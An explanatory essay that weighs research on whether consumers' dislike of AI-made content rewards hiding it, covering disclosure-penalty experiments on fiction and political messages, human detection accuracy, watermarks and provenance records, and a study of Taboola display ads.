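# Does consumer dislike of AI-made content reward hiding it?

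## How dislike of AI-made content could reward hiding it

Advertisers, shopkeepers and authors now commonly use generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. Much of the public says it dislikes the results. In most studies that show people the same work with and without a notice that AI made it, people rate the work lower when the notice is there. The disclosure penalty is this drop, whether in ratings, trust, clicks or sales. It could give the developers, sellers and users of AI a reason to remove the signs that AI made something.

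A seller of table lamps with a small online shop and no photographer might ask ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, for a picture of a lamp on a desk in the evening. The picture looks good but slightly wrong, because the light is too even, the wood has no scratches, and the books behind the lamp have blank spines. The seller can label it "image made with AI", upload it without a label, or ask for a version with some grain, a worn desk and a harsher bulb so that it passes for a snapshot.

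Buyers may react to an AI label, to an unlabelled picture that looks AI-made to them, or to a picture that is simply worse than a photograph, say because the lampshade is the wrong colour. The last is a fair complaint whoever made the image. People often lump these reactions together as dislike of AI, but they call for different responses. Correcting the colour improves the listing, while adding fake grain to make the image look like a photograph changes only what buyers believe about it.

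The argument that dislike of AI rewards hiding it needs all of the following to hold:

1. Buyers dislike AI origin itself, apart from any fault in the work.
2. They act on that dislike when they spend money.
3. They notice the AI origin, or somebody tells them.
4. Hiding costs less than the penalty it avoids.
5. Exposure is unlikely.
6. Developers respond to what their customers want.

Any of these conditions can fail. If buyers say in surveys that they dislike AI but order the lamp anyway, the seller can label the picture without losing sales. If buyers cannot tell that the picture is AI-made, the seller has more reason to stay silent about it but no need to edit it to look human-made. And if a photographer is cheap enough, dislike of AI rewards hiring one instead.

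In an example with invented figures, a label would lose the seller $200 of profit a year, touching up the content costs $20, and exposure would cost $2,000 in refunds and angry reviews. The seller then makes more by hiding the AI use than by labelling it, as long as the chance of exposure is below 9%.

Developers matter because they set the defaults. OpenAI's customer here is the seller, but the buyer, who pays OpenAI nothing for the picture, has the most to gain from knowing where it came from. If enough sellers want pictures that pass as photographs, developers face commercial pressure to help hide the pictures' origin. Regulators and a company's own public commitments can counter that pressure, and to some extent they already have. Pictures made in ChatGPT now carry two machine-readable marks of origin, whether or not the seller wants them.

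### Four carriers of information about origin

Evidence that AI made the lamp picture can sit in four different places.

| Carrier | Who sees it | Who controls it | How it disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI tell: a feature that leads people to think a machine made the work, rightly or wrongly | Anyone who looks or reads closely | The developer, through training; the user, through prompts and editing | Editing, a better prompt, a newer model |
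| AI label: a visible notice | Everyone who reads the listing | The seller or the platform | The seller leaves it out, or someone reposts the picture without it |
| Watermark: a hidden pattern in the work itself | Only software with the matching detector | The developer | Heavy cropping or compression; for text, substantial paraphrase or translation |
| Provenance record: signed data attached to the file | Anyone whose software displays it | The tool that writes it, then every platform that keeps or drops it | A screenshot, a file conversion, some uploads |

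An OpenAI help page lists both a provenance record in the Content Credentials format and a watermark called SynthID for images from ChatGPT. *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that OpenAI uses both because the record holds more detail, while the watermark is more likely to survive. The lamp seller could accidentally lose the record by taking a screenshot of the image.

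A shopper scrolling past sees neither signal, so neither can replace a label. But Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice* warns that people can forge visible marks such as labels, and that viewers who trust a mark may never look up the more reliable record behind it.

Making the lamp picture look less artificial will probably not remove its watermark. In Google's system, described in *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025), an encoder adds a signal to the finished picture, and a matching decoder looks for it later. Google's engineers want the signal to be invisible to viewers and to survive everyday changes such as compression and image effects. Extra grain or warmer light changes the signs of AI that people notice, but it is close to the kind of change the watermark was designed to survive. If the seller asks ChatGPT for a new, scruffier picture instead, that picture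 gets its own watermark.

In text, too, the watermark is separate from the tells that readers notice. OpenAI's text watermark, which ChatGPT now applies in the EU, is a statistical pattern in the model's choice of words, so cutting a few favourites such as "vibrant" leaves most of it in place. Substantial paraphrase can remove the watermark but does not reliably remove the tells. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025), a panel of five experienced readers still sorted all 60 articles in a batch correctly by majority vote after a model had paraphrased the AI-written ones. A user can therefore remove either the watermark or the tells without removing both. A developer could also train a model out of its recognisable habits and still watermark all its output, which would hide the origin from readers but let software detect it.

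### How well people recognise AI work

Most people do little better than guess when asked whether content was made by AI. *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2022) had 4,600 participants judge profiles like those on job, dating and home-rental sites, and in the main experiments they got 50 to 52% right. Neither paying them for correct answers nor telling them after each answer whether they had been right improved their accuracy. *A Representative Study on Human Detection of Artificially Generated Media Across Countries* (Frank, 2023) tested 3,002 people in the United States, Germany and China on audio, images and text, and found that most of them were guessing. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) tested 1,054 participants on news fragments and also found no reliable difference between how they judged human and machine text. This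 evidence is weaker than the study's size suggests, because machines had written about 98% of the fragments.

AI-made pictures are a little easier to detect, which matters for the lamp seller. Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues (2025), in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, collected about 287,000 judgments from more than 12,500 players of an online quiz, who were right 62% of the time. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed a test in which 11,123 readers of a popular blog judged 50 artworks, 26 of them AI-made. The median reader got 60% right. All these participants knew they were looking for AI, so a shopper comparing lamps may well do worse.

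Some readers are much better than others at spotting AI-written text. Russell and colleagues hired people to read whole non-fiction articles, half of them AI-written. Four who rarely or never used language models for writing caught 56.7% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about half of the human ones, yet reported high confidence. Five who often wrote or edited with such models caught 92.7% and wrongly flagged about 4%. The majority vote of those five was wrong on one of 300 articles.

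Five people is a tiny sample, and their results varied. One of them caught only 5 of 30 articles by OpenAI's o1-pro model, and none of 30 when the researchers had prompted the model to avoid detection. Frequent AI use also does not seem to be enough to make someone good at spotting AI text. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, gave 254 Czech speakers pairs of short passages and found that how often people used AI did not predict how well they did. The two results may be compatible, because the Czech question covered AI use of any kind and passages of about 100 words offer far fewer clues than an article. Practice with feedback did help. Participants who learned the correct answer after every pair got 65.1% right, compared with 55.4% for the rest. Without that feedback, people made the most mistakes when they felt most certain.

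All of these tests used models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may leave fewer signs that content is AI-made, but readers have had more time to learn those signs, so the figures could be higher or lower today.

Hidden AI use can be exposed even if the average reader doesn't notice it, because one practised reader can post a review that informs everyone else. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) shows that leading language models recognise AI text about as well as specialised detectors, and can often name the company whose model wrote it. OpenAI also lets the public check whether an image carries the signals that its tools add. A seller could check a rival's images this way in a minute, although finding no signals wouldn't prove that an image wasn't AI-made, since they may have been lost.

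People who expect their writing to be checked for AI seem to adapt to it. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), judges compared pairs of AI-assisted texts in which one writer had seen a warning about AI detection. They picked the warned writer's text as the human one in 54% of 1,999 comparisons. The effect is small, but the warning alone produced it.

### Disliking a style one cannot identify

People can firmly dislike AI-made work even though they often fail to spot it, partly because they tend to credit the work they like to humans. Chen and colleagues found that people were 22 percentage points more likely to call a picture human-made when it was their favourite, after allowing for how human the picture looked to everyone and how readily each person answered "human". Among those with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47% chose a favourite that AI had made, and 80% of those people believed a human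 had made it. People who make this mistake can regularly enjoy AI art without having a reason to think better of it.

The data cannot fully establish whether participants thought a picture was made by a human because they liked it, or liked it because they thought a human made it. They named their favourite after judging all the pictures, so some may have chosen only among those they already thought were made by humans. But Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in an earlier poetry experiment, where 230 people rated each poem before guessing its author.

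People also share ideas about what AI writing sounds like, and many are wrong. Jakesch and colleagues' participants took long words and unusual word pairs as signs of a machine, though humans had written most of the profiles that contained them. Because such errors are predictable, they are easy to exploit. The researchers trained software on the participants' judgments and used it to select AI-written profiles that fitted the popular idea of human writing. New participants judged those profiles human 65.7% of the time, compared with 51.7% for profiles written by humans.

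Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, examined 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers. In 4.4% of them, the reviewer suspected AI authorship. The share was 35.1% for books about generative AI and 5.7% for gardening books. Some reviewers pointed to concrete evidence, such as an author who did not seem to exist. Others used "AI-generated" to mean shallow or formulaic. Dibia did not establish who wrote the books, but an accusation on a sales page can hurt an author even if it is false.

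So the lamp seller's sales depend on perceived artificiality, which is how AI-made an unlabeled picture looks to buyers. A competitor with a real but heavily retouched photograph has the same reason to make that photograph look rougher.

### What people say and what they pay

US consumers' stated attitudes toward AI-made marketing are negative. Gallup's *Americans Aren't Sold on Businesses Using AI in Advertising*, which covers a 2026 survey with Bentley University, reports that 49% of US adults view AI-made advertisements negatively and 19% view them positively. Among those aged 18 to 29, 66% view them negatively. A small majority, 53%, accept AI for the final text, images or video of an advertisement, but 62% reject AI-made people or voices even when the business discloses them. An AI-made image of a product is therefore safer for a seller than one that also shows an AI-made person. Gartner's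 *Marketing Survey Finds 50% of Consumers Prefer Brands That Avoid Using GenAI* (2026) reports that half of US consumers would rather buy from brands that keep generative AI out of the messages, advertising and content that consumers see.

Such answers are weak evidence about sales. People can say they prefer human work without giving anything up, and the question leaves out the price of the lamp and the quality of the alternatives. The question is also about AI-made work in general, which people may not recognise when they see it. When 79% of Americans told Gallup that they had recently seen advertisements that looked AI-made, they were reporting an impression, which doesn't show whether the advertisements were AI-made.

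Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, directly compared readers' opinions with their spending. All 654 participants read the same story, which GPT-4 had written in the style of the novelist Jason Brown. Half were told that AI had written it, while the rest believed it was Brown's. The researchers stopped the story halfway and asked each reader how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up, and how many minutes of typing they would do, to see the ending. A random draw then set the price, and only readers who had offered at least that much paid it and got the ending, so nobody gained by misstating what the ending was worth to them.

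The AI label lowered ratings of the story by 0.28 standard deviations. It did not significantly change how much money or work people offered, or how long they spent reading. This was true even among the approximately 37% who said they would pay more for human writing.

The result comes from one story and very small sums, and the readers were already curious about the ending when they named their price. A shopper who sees "image made with AI" under a photo of a lamp has not yet spent any time on that lamp and can scroll to the next.

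## Sixteen experiments on labelled creative writing

Abel and Johnson used a single story, but Raj, Berg and Seamans (2026) tested far more widely whether readers rate creative writing lower when they think AI wrote it. The three management researchers ran 16 preregistered experiments with 27,491 participants between March 2023 and June 2024, and published them in the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: General* as *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*. Preregistering meant recording their plans before collecting any data, which makes it harder to pick whichever analysis gives the best result.

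### The same text with different authors

In the basic design, each participant reads one short poem or story and rates it from 1 to 7. Participants rated creativity, quality and enjoyment in the early experiments, and overall appeal in most of the later ones. ChatGPT wrote the texts in every experiment except the last. Participants were randomly assigned to read that the piece was written by AI or by a person, usually "a participant in a prior study". Both groups saw the same texts, so any reliable difference between their ratings must come from what they believed about the author.

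The AI label may have lowered ratings by prompting readers to look for real weaknesses in ChatGPT's stories. The last experiment ruled out this explanation by using five prize-winning stories from a writing competition, the oldest from 2018, which people presumably wrote without AI. Readers who thought a person had written the story rated it 4.94 on average, compared with 4.58 among those who thought AI had written it. Since the stories had no machine-made faults to find, the belief alone must have lowered the ratings. Human authors can therefore expect a similar drop in ratings when readers mistake their work for AI writing.

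The University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* reports that the AI label lowered ratings by an average of 6.2% across all the experiments, or about a third of a point on a story that would otherwise score 5.3. The trade-press article *The authenticity penalty* puts the effect at 0.24 standard deviations, close to Abel and Johnson's 0.28, and reports that it was statistically significant in 14 of the 16 experiments. With an effect of 0.24, a randomly chosen reader who saw the human label would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen reader who saw the AI label about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the label made no difference.

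The story affected ratings much more than the label did. Among the prize winners, the best-liked story scored about 2.6 points higher than the least-liked, more than six times the penalty for the AI label. If using AI raised a story's rating by even half a point, the writer could disclose it and still score higher than without AI. Raj stressed in an interview with Dolan (2026), in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, that the experiments cannot show whether AI improves stories.

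A study needs roughly 270 readers per group for an 80% chance of detecting a penalty this small. *Know Your Author* (2026), which found no significant effect of labels on short fiction, had only about 250 readers in total, split among a human label, an AI label and no label. Its readers rated the human-labelled stories slightly higher than the AI-labelled ones (4.72 against 4.52), so its result is compatible with a penalty of the size Raj and colleagues found.

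The team's early results were also less clear. *Art-ificial Intelligence*, a 2023 preprint by Raj, Berg and Seamans, reported no meaningful effect on short stories and a penalty only for emotional poems. Raj and colleagues withdrew it in June 2024. In the larger series, the penalty appears in prose as well.

### Attempts to change the penalty

Most of the 16 experiments also varied something else to see when the penalty shrinks or grows. The paper's *Online Appendix* has the results of each attempt.

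| What the researchers varied | What happened to the penalty |
|---|---|
| First-person or third-person narration | Larger for first-person poems on enjoyment only; no significant difference for stories |
| Poetry or prose; neutral, happy or sad content | No significant difference |
| Human, animal, alien or robot characters | Smaller for aliens in one experiment, larger for animals in the next; neither result recurred |
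| Asking readers to judge artistry, or objective quality and coherence | No significant difference |
| Having readers first read an article about AI's emotional or intellectual abilities | No significant difference |
| Giving factual information about the author, human or AI | No significant difference |
| Giving the author, human or AI, a name, a gender and other personal details | Larger in one experiment, unchanged in four others |

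With this many comparisons, a few will look significant by luck, so Raj and colleagues repeated the experiments that seemed to show a difference. When a humanized AI author drew a larger penalty, as they had predicted, they ran the test again with new stories and then once more with an even more human description of the AI. The difference disappeared both times.

In pre-tests, the article about AI's abilities raised people's opinion of what AI can do emotionally, but readers who had seen it marked the AI-labelled story down as much as everyone else. So the penalty does not seem to come from a belief that AI is incompetent, a belief that better models would eventually correct. Raj and colleagues also found no consistent link between the penalty and readers' age, gender or familiarity with AI tools.

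All of this evidence comes from US participants on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and it ends in mid-2024. People have read much more AI text since then. The penalty held steady over the project's 15 months, but that is a short time to judge whether people will get used to AI writing.

### Writing with AI help

Few writers who use AI have it write everything. A novelist may ask it for ideas or a second opinion on a chapter, and could reasonably hope that readers will judge work "written with AI" less harshly than work "written by AI". Four of the experiments tested this.

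| Texts | Person alone | Person using AI | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT stories, first test | 5.70 | 5.22 | 5.40 |
| ChatGPT stories, second test | 5.80 | 5.43 | 5.39 |
| ChatGPT stories, third test | 5.76 | 5.32 | 5.44 |
| Prize-winning human stories | 4.94 | 4.64 | 4.58 |

Participants gave no credit for the human contribution in any of these experiments. In the two that compared the descriptions most directly (the third and fourth rows), the difference between "a person using AI" and "AI" was well within what chance would produce, and both scored clearly below "a person".

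The descriptions were vague, though. Readers learned that someone had used an AI model to write the story, which could mean anything from checking the spelling to generating the whole text. Some may have assumed the AI wrote all of it. A more exact statement, such as "the author wrote this story and used AI to check the grammar", might do better, but these four experiments did not include one.

If vague or partial disclosure lowers ratings as much as full disclosure does, a writer who used AI only a little has the most to lose by mentioning it, because readers will mark down a work that is nearly all the writer's own. A writer who has already decided to disclose has no ratings incentive to keep the AI's share small.

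### Authenticity as an explanation

Raj and colleagues attribute the penalty to perceived authenticity, roughly how genuine the piece seems to the reader. Abel and Johnson's results point the same way, since authenticity was among the qualities their AI label hurt most.

The main evidence is a mediation analysis. This method takes an effect, here that of the label on ratings, and estimates how much of it runs through some third thing that the researchers also measured. The prize-winning stories show how it works:

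1. The AI label lowered the story's authenticity score by 0.473 points.
2. Among readers who had seen the same label, each extra point of authenticity went with 0.681 extra points of appeal.
3. Multiplying the two gives 0.32 points, the part of the penalty that runs through authenticity.
4. The whole penalty was 0.39 points, which leaves 0.07 for everything else, too little to tell apart from zero.

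Eight of the experiments measured authenticity. *The authenticity penalty* gives a combined penalty of 0.327 points, of which 0.292 ran through authenticity.

An analysis like this can rule out explanations. Raj and colleagues had suspected that people rated AI writing lower because it threatened their sense of who they are. But in both experiments that measured this threat, the label barely changed it, so the threat cannot explain the lower ratings.

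The experiments provide much weaker evidence about why the label affected ratings. People saw a randomly assigned label, but they reported how authentic they found the story in the same survey in which they rated it. Someone who enjoys a story may call it authentic for that reason, and someone who resents AI may give it low marks on every question. Either pattern would produce much the same statistical result as perceived authenticity affecting the ratings.

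Several other measures also pass the test. In the first experiment to include them, the AI label lowered the effort that readers saw in the story by 1.23 points, nearly three times its effect on authenticity. When the analysis held perceived effort constant, the AI-labelled stories scored higher than the others. Perceived effort accounted for the penalty in all three experiments that measured it, and the researchers then stopped asking about it. In later experiments, readers' liking for the author often also accounted for the penalty, as did their rating of how well the author understood human feelings.

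Raj and colleagues prefer authenticity as the explanation because it was supported every time they measured it, stayed linked to ratings after they controlled for the other measures, and seemed to them the most elegant account. Those are fair reasons to favour it, but they don't rule out effort, which they tested less often.

The label may also change how people read in general, so that many of their judgments move together. Haverals (2025), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, had 556 people compare passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau with versions by GPT-4. Some saw no labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw swapped labels. The labels shifted preferences by 13.7 percentage points towards whichever passage was labelled human, and readers could treat the same feature as a strength or a flaw depending on who they thought had written the passage.

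The explanation matters to writers who want to be open about using AI. Showing readers drafts and revisions could help if they object to a lack of effort, but it will not help much if they want to hear from a person who has felt what the story describes. An experiment could help settle which explanation is right by telling readers that one AI-assisted story took an afternoon and another took a year.

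### Labels on political arguments

An AI label does not hurt every kind of text. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) asked 1,601 Americans to rate their support for a policy from 0 to 100, before and after reading a message about it. Few people hold firm views on the four topics, which included paying college athletes and importing prescription drugs. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all the messages, but the researchers randomly told participants that the author was an expert AI model or a human policy expert, or named no author.

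The messages shifted opinions by 9.74 points on average. Of the participants who saw the AI label, 94.6% thought that AI had written the message. AI-labelled messages shifted opinions by only 1.04 points less than human-labelled ones, a difference that chance could easily produce, and by only 0.11 points more than unlabelled ones. The AI label also had no significant effect on how accurate people found the message or whether they would share it.

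The study's margin of error is wide enough to include a modest penalty for the AI label, up to 2.89 points relative to the human label, or nearly a third of the message's whole effect. When Gallegos and colleagues dropped the participants who had not believed their label, the gap grew to 1.82 points and came close to statistical significance. But that comparison is less trustworthy. More people had doubted the human label than the AI one, so after dropping them the two groups no longer differ only by chance. Older participants did respond significantly worse to the AI label than to the human one.

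Still, the effect looks smaller than in fiction. Judging from the published margin of error, opinion shifts had a standard deviation of about 16 points across participants, so a gap of 1.04 points is about 0.06 standard deviations, a quarter of the penalty for creative writing. The comparison is rough because a change of opinion and a rating of a story are different measures.

The contrast may arise partly because Raj and colleagues asked people what they thought of a text, while Gallegos and colleagues mainly recorded how the text affected people's views. A label can lower people's opinion of a text without reducing its effect on them. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments to be less persuasive when the label named AI as the author. In another, people thought an adviser less competent after learning it was AI, but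 were just as willing to use its advice or pass it on. Abel and Johnson's readers similarly rated the AI-labelled story lower but offered as much to finish it.

This can't be the whole explanation, because Gallegos and colleagues also asked people to judge the accuracy of the text itself, and the label didn't lower those ratings either. The kind of text probably matters too. A reader can weigh an argument for importing cheaper drugs without caring who wrote it, because the reasons are on the page. But a story about grief is valuable partly as one person's account, so it loses some of its value for a reader who learns that there was no such person. Gallegos and colleagues make the related point that factual and logical writing may be credible whatever its source.

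*Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) collected 990 evaluations of several kinds of writing and found that disclosing AI authorship hurt readers' opinions of social and interpersonal messages most. Readers complained of lost sincerity and too little effort. Those who knew more about AI were more forgiving, but Raj and colleagues did not find this among people familiar with AI tools.

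When Raj and colleagues told some readers to judge a story on its objective quality and coherence, the penalty stayed the same. This counts against a simple division between taste and reason, because asking people to be analytical about fiction evidently doesn't make them treat it like a policy argument. Neither team tested both kinds of text, so the explanation remains a reasonable guess.

Gallegos and colleagues expect a larger penalty if AI writes political appeals that sound more human, with personal stories and vivid images. That would give people who disguise AI writing another reason to leave off the label. For example, a campaign could lose more by disclosing that AI wrote a moving first-person letter from a worried mother than by disclosing that it wrote a list of facts.

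### Whether a writer should disclose

Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* (2025) warns lawmakers that labels alone will not protect the public from persuasive AI text. The same finding suggests that someone who uses AI to write a policy brief on drug imports has little to gain by hiding it, since disclosure reduces the brief's persuasiveness little, if at all.

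A short-story writer has something to gain from hiding AI use, but probably less than the experiments first suggest. None of the 16 included readers who saw no label. The penalty is the gap between a story that readers think is by AI and one they think is by a person, but a writer who stays silent hasn't claimed that a person wrote the story, so readers may wonder. Of the participants whom Gallegos and colleagues gave no information, 39% thought a human had written the message, 31% thought AI had, and the rest were unsure.

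If readers of fiction were equally suspicious, and the unsure ones took off half the usual penalty, an unlabelled story would already lose nearly half of the third of a point that an AI label takes off. Adding the label would then lower its rating by only about 0.18 points more. In *Know Your Author*, the unlabelled stories scored lowest, at 4.37, though the differences were small enough to be due to chance. As readers grow more suspicious of unlabelled work, a writer gains less by saying nothing and more by proving, or falsely claiming, that no AI was involved.

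The experiments also provide little evidence about money. In one, Raj and colleagues let readers give up a 10-cent bonus to read another piece, and the label made no significant difference to how many did. This agrees with Abel and Johnson's finding, but both tests are weak because the sums were tiny and the readers had already started reading. Tests on real customers, with advertisements, car listings and videos, come closer to an ordinary purchase.

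Each participant also read only one piece. But a novelist's income depends on readers coming back for the next book, and by then they may have learned that AI wrote the last one and stopped trusting the author.

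## Display advertisements that do not look AI-made

Taboola, an American advertising company, places small picture ads beside the articles on news sites such as MSN, NBC News and USA Today. In July 2023 it gave all its English-language advertisers a free tool for generating the pictures, the GenAI Ad Maker. An AI label can cut an ad's clicks by about 31%, according to The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent*. Taboola's ads carried no labels, so readers could react only to the pictures.

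In *AI in disguise*, Exner, Hartmann and colleagues (2025) used Taboola's records to test whether unlabelled AI pictures get fewer clicks when they look AI-made. The clicks came from ordinary readers who did not know they were part of a study, and the advertisers had real money at stake.

### Comparing sibling advertisements

The records cover 305,121 advertisements that ran between 3 June and 15 August 2023. Taboola showed them 16.4 billion times, and readers clicked about 116 million times. The click-through rate (clicks divided by showings) averaged 0.71%.

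Some products attract far more clicks than others whatever the picture, so comparing every AI picture with every human one would be misleading. If advertisers used the AI tool mainly for the more popular products, AI pictures would seem better than they are. In *AI in disguise*, a set of slides on the same study, Netzer, Hartmann and colleagues show four pairs of ads, each with one AI picture and one human one. Click-through rates range from about 0.5% to almost 2% across the four pairs, but differ by at most a third of a percentage point within a pair.

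Advertisers often run several versions of an ad to see which works best. One advertiser ran the caption "Unsold Gazebos Are Selling Almost For Nothing!" with both a human-made picture and an AI-made one. Exner and colleagues compared only ads that came from the same advertiser and campaign, promoted the same product, linked to the same page and started on the same day. Advertisers tend to run successful ads for longer, so the researchers counted results for each group only until its first ad stopped.

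This left 4,633 ads from 202 advertisers, in 1,186 groups of about four. About a quarter of the pictures came from the AI tool. The researchers call each group a quasi-experiment because it resembles an experiment, except that the advertisers chose the pictures.

Across these groups, AI pictures had a click-through rate of 0.76% and human-made ones 0.65%. The advantage disappeared when the researchers compared each AI picture only with its siblings and allowed for the date, the wording and the look of the ad. AI pictures then did about 4% worse, with a margin of error from 13% worse to 6% better. The lamp seller benefits even if the two kinds of picture perform equally, because the AI picture costs nothing. Smaller and less experienced advertisers gained more from AI pictures than large ones did.

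### Four click-through rates

To measure how artificial the 1,751 different pictures looked, the researchers had five workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, rate each one. They converted the ratings, on a five-point scale from "definitely human-made" to "definitely AI-generated", into a score from 0 to 1. AI pictures averaged 0.49 and human-made ones 0.38.

The raters were often wrong. They thought 41% of the AI pictures and 25% of the human ones were likely or definitely AI-made. Splitting the ads by both real and apparent origin gives four click-through rates.

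| | Does not look AI-made | Looks AI-made |
|---|---|---|
| AI picture | 0.79% | 0.62% |
| Human-made picture | 0.67% | 0.55% |

Over 100,000 showings, an AI picture that did not look AI-made would get about 790 clicks, compared with 620 for one that did. The first column includes pictures the raters were unsure about, so a picture in it may not look especially human. MediaCat's *Disguised AI ads outperform human ones* gives the same four rates from the revised paper, which Exner and colleagues published in December 2025 with a fifth author, Ziqian Ding. The detailed calculations below use the January 2025 version.

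### The regression by hand

The four rates mix different products and campaigns, so Exner and colleagues also estimated how perceived artificiality matters among sibling ads. They used a logistic regression, which predicts the odds of a click, meaning the number of showings that led to a click divided by the number that did not. When fewer than one showing in a hundred leads to a click, 10% higher odds mean almost 10% more clicks.

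Two numbers from the regression are enough to compare an AI picture with a human one that looks equally artificial. The AI-image coefficient is 0.2872, and its interaction with perceived artificiality is −0.5175. If *s* is the artificiality score that both pictures share, then:

ln(odds for the AI picture ÷ odds for the human picture) = 0.2872 − 0.5175 × *s*

1. At a score of 0, where both pictures look definitely human-made, the right-hand side is 0.2872. Since e^0.2872 is about 1.33, the AI picture has 33% higher odds of a click.
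2. At a score of 1, it is 0.2872 − 0.5175 = −0.2303. Since e^−0.2303 is about 0.79, the AI picture has 21% lower odds.
3. The two pictures draw level when 0.5175 × *s* equals 0.2872, at a score of about 0.55.
4. At 0.49, the average score of the AI pictures, the result is 0.034, or about 3% higher odds. This fits the finding that AI and human pictures do about equally well overall.

The 33% estimate has a wide margin of error, from about 10% to 62%. Few of the AI pictures were at either end of the scale, with 6% looking definitely human-made and 8% definitely AI-made.

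A seller who has already decided to use AI needs to compare AI pictures that look more artificial with ones that look less so. The regression coefficient on perceived artificiality is −0.1735 for human-made pictures and, with the interaction term added, −0.691 for AI pictures. By this estimate, an AI picture that looks "likely human-made" (0.25) gets about 41% more clicks than one that looks "likely AI-generated" (0.75). If the seller could get those extra clicks just by changing the prompt, for example by asking ChatGPT for a messier desk, the reward for disguising AI pictures would be large.

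The evidence that human-made pictures lose clicks when they look AI-made is weak. Taboola tells its customers that ads which look synthetic do worse even when humans made them, and the raw click rates, 0.55% against 0.67%, are consistent with that. But the estimated effect for human-made pictures is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

### Visual features that people take for AI

Exner and colleagues measured features a seller could change, such as colour, contrast and the size of any faces. They estimated which features made people think a picture was AI-made, and which were actually more common in the AI pictures.

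| Feature | What people took it for | How common it was in AI pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Strong colours | AI | More common |
| Warm colours | AI | More common |
| Visible text | AI | Less common |
| Small or medium-sized faces | Human | Less common |
| Large faces | Human | Probably more common |
| Realistic appearance | Human | No clear difference |

People interpreted colour correctly but were wrong to take text as a sign of AI. Image generators were notorious for garbled lettering, so lettering made the raters suspicious. But the AI tool seldom put text in its pictures, and most of the pictures that advertisers chose didn't have this fault. With other features held equal, a picture with text had about 70% lower odds of being AI-made than one without.

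The difference over faces comes partly from the tool. BestMediaInfo's *AI-generated ads deliver human-level CTR in live campaigns* attributes the large faces to advertising practices that Taboola built into the GenAI Ad Maker. Advertisers have long used faces because they attract attention, so Taboola need not have been trying to hide that the ads were AI-made. But the tool's default made AI pictures look more human-made without the advertiser having to ask.

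Across all the features, the two lists were only weakly correlated (−0.19), and the correlation could be due to chance.

In the January 2025 version of *AI in Disguise*, pictures with high aesthetic scores looked more human-made, but the abstract of the 2026 version (Netzer, 2026) describes aesthetics as a sign of AI. The findings on large faces and strong colours have the same direction in both versions, so they are safer to rely on.

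Even a perfect list would not help much in disguising a picture. The measured features and the picture's real origin together explain only about 12% of the variation in how artificial the pictures looked. AI pictures also looked somewhat more artificial than human ones with the same measured features, so the raters were noticing something the researchers had not measured. Toning down the colours may help a little, but it doesn't change most of what makes a picture look AI-made.

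### Whether looking AI-made causes the lost clicks

Pictures were not randomly assigned to look AI-made, so the ones that do may also be worse pictures. For example, a lamp with its cord growing out of the desk looks AI-made, but readers might skip it because of the cord without thinking about AI.

Looking AI-made hurt human-made pictures significantly less than it hurt AI-made ones, although the harm should have been about equal if readers disliked everything that looked AI-made. Exner and colleagues take this to mean that readers punish AI pictures in particular when they sense their origin. But readers of a news site could judge a picture's origin only by looking at it, and the raters had already scored how AI-made it looked. A simpler explanation is that a high score often reflected a real fault in AI pictures but only an unusual style in human ones.

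There is also evidence against the idea that faults in the pictures explain the lost clicks. When the researchers controlled for the pictures' quality, realism, aesthetics and other measured features, the overall penalty for looking AI-made hardly shrank, from −0.376 to −0.347. If faults do explain the lost clicks, those measures must have missed most of the faults. A handful of raters also cannot score each picture very precisely, and such random errors usually make a relationship look weaker than it is. An experiment could settle this by running two versions of the same picture that show the lamp equally well but differ in how artificial they look.

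Taboola's software also controls who sees which ad. It showed AI pictures about 27% less often per day than their siblings, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance, and it may also have shown them to different people. The main results held in data from only the first few days of each ad, before the software had learned much about it, so the software's choices probably don't fully explain those results.

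For campaigns that aimed at purchases, Exner and colleagues checked how often a click led to one. They found no significant difference between AI and human pictures, and no sign that looking AI-made mattered at this stage. If the same share of clickers buy, more clicks bring more sales. But the estimate is very imprecise. It is compatible with AI-looking pictures producing anywhere from about a third fewer purchases per click to 40% more, so sellers cannot tell from the study how much they would earn by hiding that a picture is AI-made.

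The GenAI Ad Maker also used an old image model, Stable Diffusion 2, from 2022. When the researchers remade 48 of the ads with two models from 2024, the new pictures looked less artificial, but their average rating was still close to the middle of the scale. MediaCat reports a similar result from the revised paper, which also tested models from 2025. As models improve, sellers will have fewer signs of AI to remove, and they may gain the advantage of disguise without any effort or intent to deceive.

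### Advice to make AI less visible

The marketing industry has responded to the Taboola study with advice on making AI ads look less AI-made. EMARKETER's *AI ads that feel human drive stronger engagement* tells marketers that the opportunity lies in "using AI invisibly". *Sibling Rivalry*, a summary from the Marketing Science Institute, suggests scoring ads for how AI-made they look before launch, so that advertisers can avoid the penalty. Taboola warns its customers about heavy colour and gloss, and recommends large, natural-looking faces.

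Much of this would be sensible advice for any picture, and none of it requires an advertiser to lie about using AI. But once pictures are scored on how AI-made they look, developers can optimise for a low score. A company could generate a hundred pictures of the lamp and have software pick the one that people would find least artificial, much as Jakesch and colleagues did with written profiles. This would remove many of the signs that readers rely on, without the company editing a picture or making a false claim.

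### Video ads that people could not identify

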